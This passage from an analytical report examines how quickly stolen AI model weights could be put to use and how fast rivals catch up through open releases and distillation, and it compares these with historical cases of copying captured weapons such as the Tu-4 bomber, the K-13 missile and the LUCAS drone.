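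The file was already in the format that llama.cpp used, so hobbyists with enough memory could run the model immediately. Retraining it took slightly longer. The weights had been compressed by rounding each one to fewer digits, and the usual training software works with weights stored at full length. Users therefore had to convert the file back first, which did not recover the lost precision. Retrained versions such as Senku-70B followed in February. Later that month Mistral released a newer model, Mistral Large, and kept its weights private.

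Miqu's origin may be better evidence than the leak for the view that stolen weights would work at once. Mensch said that Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2, and had finished the main part of that training in late September 2023, on the day it released another model. Mistral, which used Meta's weights legitimately, had a considerably better model about ten weeks after Meta published Llama 2. It was a strong AI company with its own cluster of chips, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the kind of thief that governments worry about.

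| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 6 October 2022 | 3 March 2023 | 28 January 2024 |
| Use by outsiders | Close to the official service by 11 October | On laptops by 10 March | Tested by 31 January |
| First notable derivative | Possibly Anything V3, November 2022 | Alpaca, 13 March, perhaps from an official copy | Retrained versions, February 2024 |
| Number of weights | About 1 billion | 7 to 65 billion | 70 billion |

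### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

More recent incidents add little to these dates. Details of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss leaked in August 2025, a few days before the company published the weights. A breach at the music generator Suno in November 2025 exposed source code that reportedly shows how the company collected millions of songs for training. Suno described the code as outdated, and Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* does not mention weights. There is also no public sign that anyone has run the weights exposed at Fireworks AI.

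LLaMA and Miqu therefore remain the closest cases to a theft of a leading closed model, and they were easy ones. Meta had described LLaMA's design in a paper and was already giving the weights to researchers. Miqu had the same design as Llama 2, and NovelAI's model shared most of its design with Stable Diffusion. Free software for running the models existed before two of the leaks and came out a week after the third.

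The leaked models were also small. At two bytes per weight, the smallest LLaMA model takes up 14 gigabytes, and compression cuts that to about 4, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. A model with a trillion weights is more than 140 times as large and needs a rack of specialised chips. The three leaks therefore show that a captor who already has suitable machines and software can get a copy working in days, but not how long it would take a captor who has to find the machines and software first.

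### What the weights leave out

The file does not include the training data, apart from fragments the model has memorised, or explain the training methods, such as the order in which the developer used the data or how it scored answers. OpenAI did not publish the underlying code and data when it published gpt-oss (Engadget, *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*). Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, says the company kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself. OpenAI evidently thought it could give away a fairly strong model and still keep its ability to make better ones to itself. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, it released GPT-5 without publishing the weights.

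How much a thief would miss these things depends on the model. LLaMA's developers used only publicly available data, so a rival could have collected much the same material. Data that a company paid experts to write or gathered from its own users is harder to replace. A thief can also take the training code along with the model, as happened at NovelAI, so that theft is a poor test of what outsiders can do with weights alone.

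The clearest thing missing from stolen files is the owner's next model, which doesn't exist yet at the time of the theft. NovelAI later built its third image model on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes several changes to the training. None of this was in the files that leaked in 2022. A thief competing for customers would fall behind the owner's newer models within a year or so, but someone who wanted the model for a single hacking campaign might never need a successor.

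## The view that rivals catch up without theft

How quickly a thief can use a stolen model matters little if the thief would soon have had an equally good one anyway. Some people expect a theft to have little effect because the leading developers' rivals are only months behind. A theft saves a rival only those months, and the rival then has to steal again or return to its own research to keep up.

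This argument can hold even if stolen weights work on the day of the theft. But it requires rivals to catch up reliably, even when developers try to stop them from learning from the developers' models.

### How long others took to match GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020 and kept the weights private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, traces how other groups came to have similar models. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3.

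A deliberate copy took much longer. Cottier counted a model as a replica only if its makers trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried and failed before Meta became the first to succeed, with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the original.

The main obstacle was the cost of computing power, which Cottier estimates at $49 million for OpenAI's GPT-3, including trial runs and failures. The next obstacle was finding people who had trained large models before. Data was cheap by comparison, and developers had published most of the methods. Cottier was fairly confident that no university, state laboratory or very small company had built such a model alone in those two years.

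Latecomers benefited from waiting. Meta spent about $6 million on computing for its replica of GPT-3 and needed a core team of 11 people, compared with 25 for the original. By then, chips had improved and other groups had released tools for training large models.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers. According to Cottier, they were behind because they had not realised, until they read OpenAI's papers, how useful such a model would be or how predictably models improve with size. Cottier estimates that without those papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover this, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

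The time saved by stealing GPT-3's weights would have depended on the thief. DeepMind would have gained at most seven months. A hobbyist would have gained far more. In November 2022, almost two and a half years after GPT-3 appeared, Cottier was 90 percent confident that no clearly better model could be freely downloaded.

Later breakthroughs spread faster. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

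### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of open-weight models roughly indicates how much time a thief without a strong laboratory would save by stealing weights. A company that trains good models itself may save less.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model from January to May 2026, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. The lag was the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

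The result depends on what "clearly better" means. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores and used a generous test, treating the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required its main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The choice of test matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in April 2026. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier, but the margins of error overlap widely.

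Epoch gives two reasons its figure may be too low. Leading companies do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. If developers tune their models to the public tests, the longer figure better reflects what a thief would gain.

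Governments have run their own tests, mostly because they worry about hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The institute also ran a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of what they could do to a well-guarded company.

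CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar result. It rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 on hacking and equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tests.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks combined | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
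| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Best available | 8 to 10 months |

The lag does not seem to be shrinking steadily. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. AISI did see the lag on hacking shrink, however. It had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

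All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, whereas a thief cares how long today's best model will stay unmatched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the difference using another combined index. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60, and no one knew how soon an open-weight model would reach that score. AISI makes the same reservation about two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured.

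The work that rivals' models can do is probably better evidence of catching up than a gain of a few points on a benchmark index. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

This view also depends on developers continuing to release open-weight models. Ho notes that Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, and that Meta has changed its position on open releases more than once. If the strongest open-weight developers stopped releasing their weights, theft would save an actor without a laboratory much more than six months.

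### How distillation works

Rivals catch up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer writes or gathers many questions and sends them to the teacher as a paying customer would. It collects the answers, and the intermediate reasoning if it can get it. It discards bad answers, often by having a model score them, then trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same questions.

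A few thousand good examples can be enough for a narrow purpose. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the results of one expensive query.

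Copying a broader range of capabilities takes more tokens. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, transfers some skills better than others. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while R1 scored 79.8 percent. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 percent on AIME but 83.9 percent on an easier mathematics test, where R1 scored 97.3 percent. Distilled models also tend to be weak at recalling facts.

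The copier does not get the teacher's weights, so it needs another capable model to start from. It usually sees only the words the teacher produced, not the probabilities the teacher assigned to the other possible words. Someone who stole the weights would have those probabilities and could distil the model more thoroughly. Imitation also does not replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and learning from its successes and failures. Ho thinks a copier still has to build the practice tasks and do much of that training itself.

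Ho guesses that distillation lets a company come close to a leading model with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. That saving would not fully make up for the gap in spending, since Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The saving can be much larger for a company that wants only one skill, such as mathematics.

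### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass on requests from countries where the American companies do not sell access.

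The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax improved its M2 model with reasoning and programming skills from Claude and Gemini.

Parts of the advisory are careless, however. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they came out in August and September 2025. Among the models Moonshot distilled, it includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download. These slips are a reason to prefer the developers' own counts, but they don't show that the campaigns were invented.

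Anthropic has disclosed the most about distillation attacks. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax more than 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI News adds that one of the three moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

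By September the totals were far larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five companies. The periods differ so much that a daily average is the fairest comparison:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
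| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Some of the exchanges may not have been used as training examples. The agencies themselves write that MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary internal programming, and such traffic may be hard to tell apart from distillation.

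China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. That is true, and Anthropic and the agencies accept that the technique is legitimate. They object to the fake accounts and broken terms of use. Whether this still counts as catching up without theft is partly a legal question. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but US officials told Chinese regulators in July that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property.

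### How much of the catching up is distillation

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position in between, writing that the advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

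None of them has published an estimate that others could check, and all have something at stake. Anthropic sells the model being copied. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and those limits look less effective if Chinese companies are advancing through their own ingenuity.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes about them, describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven. A laboratory with no training process of its own for a skill can improve enormously by copying a model that has that skill. But most distillation is the more mundane work of using a model to clean up and refine data the laboratory already has, which several companies' models can do.

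Chinese laboratories also learn from one another. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others close the remaining gap with further training. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2 and, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports, attributed every gain to further training of the same base model. Those gains could have come with or without distillation, since distilled answers would also be added during further training.

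Better evidence may come from attempts to stop distillation. In October Anthropic reported that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, Chinese models should start to fall behind over the following year, unless their developers turn to other American models. If they keep pace anyway, the two people who spoke to Reuters were probably right.

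If a rival depends on distillation and loses access to the model it distills from, it will take longer to build an equal one. Stealing the weights would then save it more time, so developers who block distillation have more reason to guard their weights.

### What a few months are worth

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most customers, and a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it. A thief inside the developer's network does not have to wait for the release. Suppose a developer keeps a model to itself for four months and rivals match it six months after its release. Someone who copied the weights on the first day would have the model up to ten months before rivals matched it, although the lag measured from release would be only six months.

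Even a lead of a few months can matter in hacking. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before anyone can use the same ability without safeguards. A theft would shorten that time, possibly without defenders knowing.

The time that matters can be much shorter than a month. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox by using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users as an update. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases. Each attack needed one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop. GLM-5.3 is free to download, so no theft was needed, which supports the view that rivals catch up anyway. But a criminal who had stolen an equally capable model half a year earlier could have attacked while software makers were still used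 to having more time.

AI research is the other case in which months could matter a lot. Ho expects leading companies to make more use of their best models to speed up their own research, which would widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 Ho thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The wider the lead, the more time a theft would save. The thief could also use the stolen model for research, if it had enough chips. If the model doubled the pace of that research, a six-month head start would produce a year's worth of progress, and the thief could keep some of the advantage after everyone else had an equal model.

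## How long captured weapons took to copy, and what resisted copying

The Gillis' theory gives reasons to expect slow copying, but a defender also needs to know roughly how long copying takes. Five attempts to copy a rival's weapon offer some evidence. The Soviet Union copied an American bomber in the 1940s and an American missile about ten years later. Iran got hold of an American stealth drone in 2011 and has since built aircraft that look like it. China has worked for decades to match foreign jet engines. The United States used its own version of an Iranian attack drone in combat in 2026.

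Having a specimen to take apart seems to have helped least with engines. China's engines are a useful example, although they are not strictly a case of capture, because China bought most of its specimens.

### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The B-29 Superfortress had pressurised cabins, and its gunners aimed remote-controlled turrets with an analogue computer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the programme's cost at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project's. The Soviet Union asked for B-29s under Lend-Lease but never got any. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 made an emergency landing near Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crew and kept the aircraft. Two more landed intact that year, and a fourth crashed.

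At first nobody tried to copy the bombers. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* describes how navy pilots relabelled the switches using an English dictionary and the manuals they found on board, then began test flights in January 1945. Stalin ordered an exact copy only on 22 June 1945, almost eleven months after the first landing. He gave the designer Andrei Tupolev two years and cancelled the bomber Tupolev was already working on.

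Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept another as a reference and flew the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings, according to CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'* (2001), though some accounts give 105,000 as the number of drawings. About 900 factories and research institutes worked on the copy.

Sheet metal was an unexpectedly large problem. The standard skin of the B-29 was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres, but Soviet mills rolled metric sheet. Using 1.8-millimetre sheet would have made each panel 13 percent heavier and reduced the aircraft's range, while thinner sheet might have failed. Engineers therefore worked out how strong each part had to be and chose its thickness accordingly, using between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres for the skin. The Soviet copy weighed only about 1 percent more than the original. The engineers also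 had to analyse the American alloys, plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants, and get Soviet factories to produce materials they had never made before.

Stalin wanted an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others. Tupolev still got exceptions where Soviet industry already had something good enough. The largest exception was the engine, the ASh-73TK, which the Soviet designer Arkadiy Shvetsov had developed from a line of American Wright engines that the Soviet Union had built under licence for years. It gave 2,300 horsepower, slightly more than the B-29's Wright engine, but it also overheated and caught fire, as the American one did. Soviet cannon replaced the machine guns. No Soviet factory could make tyres large enough, so agents bought them as war surplus in the West.

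The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, just under 34 months after the first B-29 landed and 23 months after Stalin's order. A passenger version had flown the previous November, but it hardly counts as a working copy because it contained parts from the dismantled B-29. The Tu-4 was in large-scale service by 1949, and by 1950 the Soviet air force had nine regiments of 32 bombers each. Factories built 847 in all.

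By then the design was ageing. The B-29 had entered combat in June 1944, and American losses of B-29s in the Korean War confirmed that propeller-driven bombers were becoming obsolete. The Tu-4 could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight, and jet bombers began to replace it in 1954. Until then, the Tu-4 gave the Soviet Union a way to deliver an atomic bomb, and one first dropped such a bomb in a test in October 1951.

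According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, published by Canada's national science museums, the Soviet air force did not expect a heavy bomber of its own in service until the early 1950s. That suggests the capture saved perhaps one to three years, though nobody knows the exact figure. Tupolev believed that the cancelled design could have beaten the B-29 on range and payload, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. The estimate leaves out what Soviet factories learned from the work and used on later aircraft.

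### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder is an American air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of a jet engine. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, attributes its success to the simplicity that physicist William McLean demanded of the design team at a US Navy test station. It had to be no larger than an existing 5-inch rocket, and the team mostly used components already available. The Navy deployed it in July 1956.

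In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese fighters, the first use of guided air-to-air missiles in combat. One missile hit a Chinese jet without exploding, and the pilot landed with it stuck in the aircraft. Others fell on Chinese soil. China eventually gave missiles and fragments to the Soviet Union but held back the heat-detecting seeker for some time. On 28 November the Soviet government ordered a copy. I. I. Toropov, probably the same Toropov who had copied the B-29's gun controls, led the work.

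Soviet engineers found the missile much simpler than their own designs, and some of its best ideas were easy to see. Missilery.info, a reference site on missiles, describes one that keeps the missile from rolling. Small toothed wheels at the edges of the fins spin in the airflow at 40,000 to 60,000 revolutions a minute and act as gyroscopes. When the missile starts to roll, each wheel tilts a flap that stops the roll, so the missile doesn't need a separate control circuit. An engineer who examined the missile could work out what the wheels did and machine copies.

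The propellant and the seeker were harder to copy. Soviet industry could not make the American fuel mixture, so the copy, named the K-13, used a less effective one. Two institutes competed to design a seeker on the American principle because neither could reproduce the original. Soviet engineers also increased the start-up time from 11 seconds to 22 to make the missile easier to manufacture.

The K-13, the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder missile, first flew with working guidance in October 1959, 13 months after the capture, and the government ordered mass production in February 1960. An improved version with a longer range, the first made in very large numbers, entered service in March 1962. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for the Soviet Union, also passed on information about the Sidewinder, so the captured missiles may not have been the only source for the copy. Soviet accounts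 mention only the missiles from China.

Unlike the Tu-4, the K-13 was up to date when it arrived. The United States was still making the missile the K-13 copied, the AIM-9B, and had built more than 80,000 by 1962, according to *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder*. In 1966 North Vietnamese pilots fired 46 K-13s and claimed 16 American aircraft, a success rate of 35 percent. Young puts the rate for American Sidewinders in the same war at 10 to 15 percent by late 1968.

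These rates do not show that the copy was better. The North Vietnamese figure comes from the pilots' own claims. Those pilots could also often choose when to attack, while American crews had little practice with the missile and often fired it outside its limits.

The Soviet Union soon fell behind. After studying a better American version captured in Vietnam, it began work on a second copy in November 1967 and adopted it in January 1974. Two years later the United States started producing the AIM-9L, which could hit an aircraft from any direction, including head-on.

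China had the missiles first, but the Soviet Union, which had an established missile industry, had a working copy about eight years sooner. China finished testing its version only in 1967, about nine years after the capture, even though the Soviet Union had given it full documentation for the K-13 and several samples in return in 1961. Weak industry was one cause of the delay, but the Soviet Union had also withdrawn its advisers in 1960, and China went through famine and political upheaval in those years.

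### The RQ-170 and Iran's flying wings

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone that had come down largely intact on its territory. Iranian officials said they had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. The RQ-170 is a flying wing, with no separate body or tail.

Iranian state television showed what it called a copy of the RQ-170 in May 2014 and broadcast film of one in flight that November. If the film was genuine, Iran had a flying copy of the shape just under three years after the capture. In 2016 Iran presented the Saegheh, a smaller drone with a similar outline that it said could carry bombs. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed from Syria, and the Israeli air force said the drone's design came from the RQ-170. Later that year Iran released footage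 that it said showed such drones attacking Islamic State in Syria.

The shape is easier to copy, because anyone with the aircraft can measure it and make moulds for a fibreglass version. How well the aircraft hides from radar also depends on its coatings, how precisely the panels and edges fit, and how well the air intake conceals the engine. The original's sensors, data links and software mattered at least as much to its work as a spy aircraft. Photographs and parades reveal very little about any of these features.

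Israel tracked the drone before shooting it down in 2018, which is some evidence that it performed worse than the original. But that was a single flight against one of the world's best air defences, and the original might not have escaped either. Fifteen years after the capture, there is no good public evidence that Iran has matched the RQ-170's stealth or sensors. It does seem to have gained a family of usable armed drones, which is a more modest result. Iran already had a drone industry in 2011, so how much the capture sped up their development is unknown.

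### Jet engines that China could buy and take apart

A fighter's jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine. The gas is hot enough to melt the turbine blades, which survive partly because cooler air flows through channels inside them and partly because of how makers cast them. Metal normally solidifies into many small crystals, and under great heat and strain it tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between the crystals. Makers of advanced engines avoid this by growing each blade as a single crystal. They draw the mould slowly out of a furnace so that the metal solidifies from one end to the other.

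An engineer can saw a blade in half, trace the channels and analyse the alloy, but cannot learn from the blade how fast the mould moved, how the temperature varied along the mould or how many castings failed before the maker found settings that worked. The general method was public, and Chandrashekar (2011) traces its history through American patents and published papers. China had both the method and finished blades, but still had to learn how to produce good ones reliably.

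China had plenty of foreign jet engines to study. In the early 1980s it bought CFM56 airliner engines, whose core came from an American bomber engine, and from 1992 it received Russian AL-31F engines with its Su-27 fighters. China began work on its own engine of the same class, the WS-10, in the 1980s, but it entered regular service only around 2010. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's Air University, attributes delays to poor quality control of the single-crystal blades.

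Copying airframes went much better. According to Design World, China was cut off from Western arms and relied on Russian fighters, copies of them and some designs of its own, and it had added more than 500 advanced combat aircraft since 2000 by the time its J-15 fighter was practising carrier landings. *Jet Engine Development in China* (Collins and Erickson, 2011) called high-performance engines "a final step toward fully independent fighter production" in its title.

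Jet engines depend on unusually specialised suppliers, and buying a complete engine doesn't provide any of those suppliers' machines. In *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"*, Aakash counts only four companies that build the furnaces for casting blades, in Germany, the United States and France. He says a single blade depends on products from about 100 companies in 15 countries.

China may now have largely solved the problem. Alpha Defense's *The Dragon's Combustion Chamber* (2026) reports that China is producing the WS-15, an engine for the J-20 that matches the thrust-to-weight ratio of the F-22's F119. That ratio is a limited test, because a maker can increase thrust by running an engine hotter, which shortens its life. Even if the WS-15 is as good as the report suggests, it comes about twenty years after the F119 entered service.

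While it waited, China bought Russian engines in large numbers for its fighters, including early J-20s. It could use these engines at once, but it took decades to make an equivalent.

### The Shahed-136 and LUCAS

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian attack drone with a triangular wing and a rear propeller. It explodes when it reaches its target. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Russia received its first shipment in August 2022 and that Ukrainian forces recovered wreckage near Kupiansk on 13 September.

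The United States took much longer to show interest. Altman (2026), in *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon*, interviewed Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who debated the Gillis in 2019 and worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. Horowitz recalled that the United States first obtained a Shahed in early 2024 and that a proposal for an American version reached his office that May.

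Horowitz said nobody at the Pentagon called it a terrible idea, but no one had budgeted for it. His office needed tens of millions of dollars, a tiny sum by Pentagon standards, and had to win over research officials, the armed services and eventually the deputy secretary of defense. He blames a habit the American military formed after the Cold War of buying small numbers of the best weapons and seeing little value in second-best ones. Thousands of Russian launches against Ukraine helped change that view.

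The Arizona company SpektreWorks presented the American drone, LUCAS, in July 2025. By late November a LUCAS squadron was at a base in the Middle East, and Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) reported the deployment on 3 December. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran.

DroneXL (2026) praises the seven months between the copy's public debut and its use in combat. The delay was about two years from when the United States obtained a Shahed, and 41 months from the wreckage at Kupiansk. Twenty of those 41 months had passed before the proposal reached Horowitz's office.

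Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, said the Americans captured the drone, pulled out its insides, sent it home and brought it back with a "Made in America" label (EurAsian Times, 2026). The copying was probably less direct. SpektreWorks also makes a target drone that imitates the Shahed for air-defence training, and Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, thinks LUCAS is most likely an armed version of that target drone.

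If so, LUCAS is a much smaller weapon than the Shahed it copies. The target drone weighs at most 81.5 kilograms in total, whereas the warhead alone on the first Shaheds in Ukraine weighed about 54 kilograms. LUCAS seems to have the Shahed's shape and purpose but a smaller payload. Some LUCAS drones carry a camera and a satellite link, which those early Shaheds lacked.

Commercial parts made copying quick. The Shahed's engine is itself an Iranian copy of a German one, and a Russian factory switched to Chinese copies of the same design to stop depending on Iran. The original body is mostly fibreglass and carbon fibre around a light honeycomb. Russian engineers have added cheap security cameras, mobile-phone modems and the Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists. Horowitz said that modified commercial manufacturing can produce LUCAS, so it faces fewer production limits than America's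 advanced missiles.

Production can start quickly when the inventor helps. In late 2022 Russia agreed to pay Iran $1.75 billion for the right to build the drone, and Iran at first supplied components for assembly. Russian factories were producing their own variants in 2023.

LUCAS was not yet in use at scale when it first saw combat. In mid-March the Pentagon was still planning mass production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). Robotics Press' *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* gives a unit cost of up to $55,000.

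In 2026 Russia also introduced two jet-powered successors to the design, one of which can reach 311 miles an hour, compared with 120 for the SpektreWorks target drone. Using the older design mattered less against Iran than it might against Russia. Cooper called LUCAS indispensable, but that is weak evidence of its value because commanders rarely criticize a new weapon during a war.

### What separated quick copies from slow ones

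The number of parts predicts these delays poorly. Aakash puts a jet engine at just over 40,000 parts, fewer than half as many as Tupolev's team catalogued in the B-29, yet the engine took several times as long to match. This suggests that a few very difficult parts can delay copying more than tens of thousands of ordinary ones. It is compatible with the Gillis' argument, since they also stress how precisely modern parts must work together.

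A copier can avoid making a difficult part if someone sells it. SpektreWorks could buy small engines and electronics on the world market, and Soviet agents could buy tyres. China could buy complete jet engines, but making them required experience in casting the blades, which it could not buy.

Substitution helped even more. The Soviet bomber used a Soviet engine and slightly different sheet metal, the Soviet missile burned a weaker fuel, and the American drone probably carries a smaller warhead. All of them still did roughly the job their makers wanted. Turbine blades leave little room for substitution, because a slightly worse alloy or casting can force the engine to run cooler, with less thrust, or make it wear out much sooner. Stealth also leaves little room, and Iran may have succeeded mainly by settling for less of it.

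The captor's existing industry determined which substitutes were available. The Soviet Union had Shvetsov's engine because it had spent years building Wright engines under licence. China had the Sidewinder before the Soviet Union did, but lacked missile factories and design bureaus comparable to the Soviet ones.

Political priority is the hardest factor to judge. Stalin's order put all of Soviet industry behind the Tu-4, and fear of the secret police kept people at work for 12 to 14 hours a day. China also gave engines high priority and spent billions of dollars on them, but did not get quick results. Priority seems to shorten the delay before work starts and the wait for money and parts more than the time needed to master a difficult process. About a third of the delay for the Tu-4, and nearly half of the 41 months for LUCAS, passed before anyone ordered or proposed a copy. A rival may start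 sooner next time, so defenders can't count on that delay.

Most of the years in these cases went into producing a second example, a stage that a thief skips by copying a weights file. Using the captured weapon itself took far less time. Soviet pilots, for example, were flying a captured B-29 within six months.

Five cases are too few for a meaningful average, and they share the usual bias towards successful copies. Several of the factors occurred together, so nobody can say how the Tu-4 project would have gone with Stalin's backing but without Shvetsov's engine. The evidence is also uneven. Much of the Tu-4's history comes from the recollections of Leonid Kerber, one of Tupolev's colleagues, while the dates for Iran's first copies come from state television.

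The delays below run from capture or, for China's engines, from the first AL-31F deliveries in 1992.

| Copy | Capture | First working copy | Use at scale | Hard to copy | How current on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
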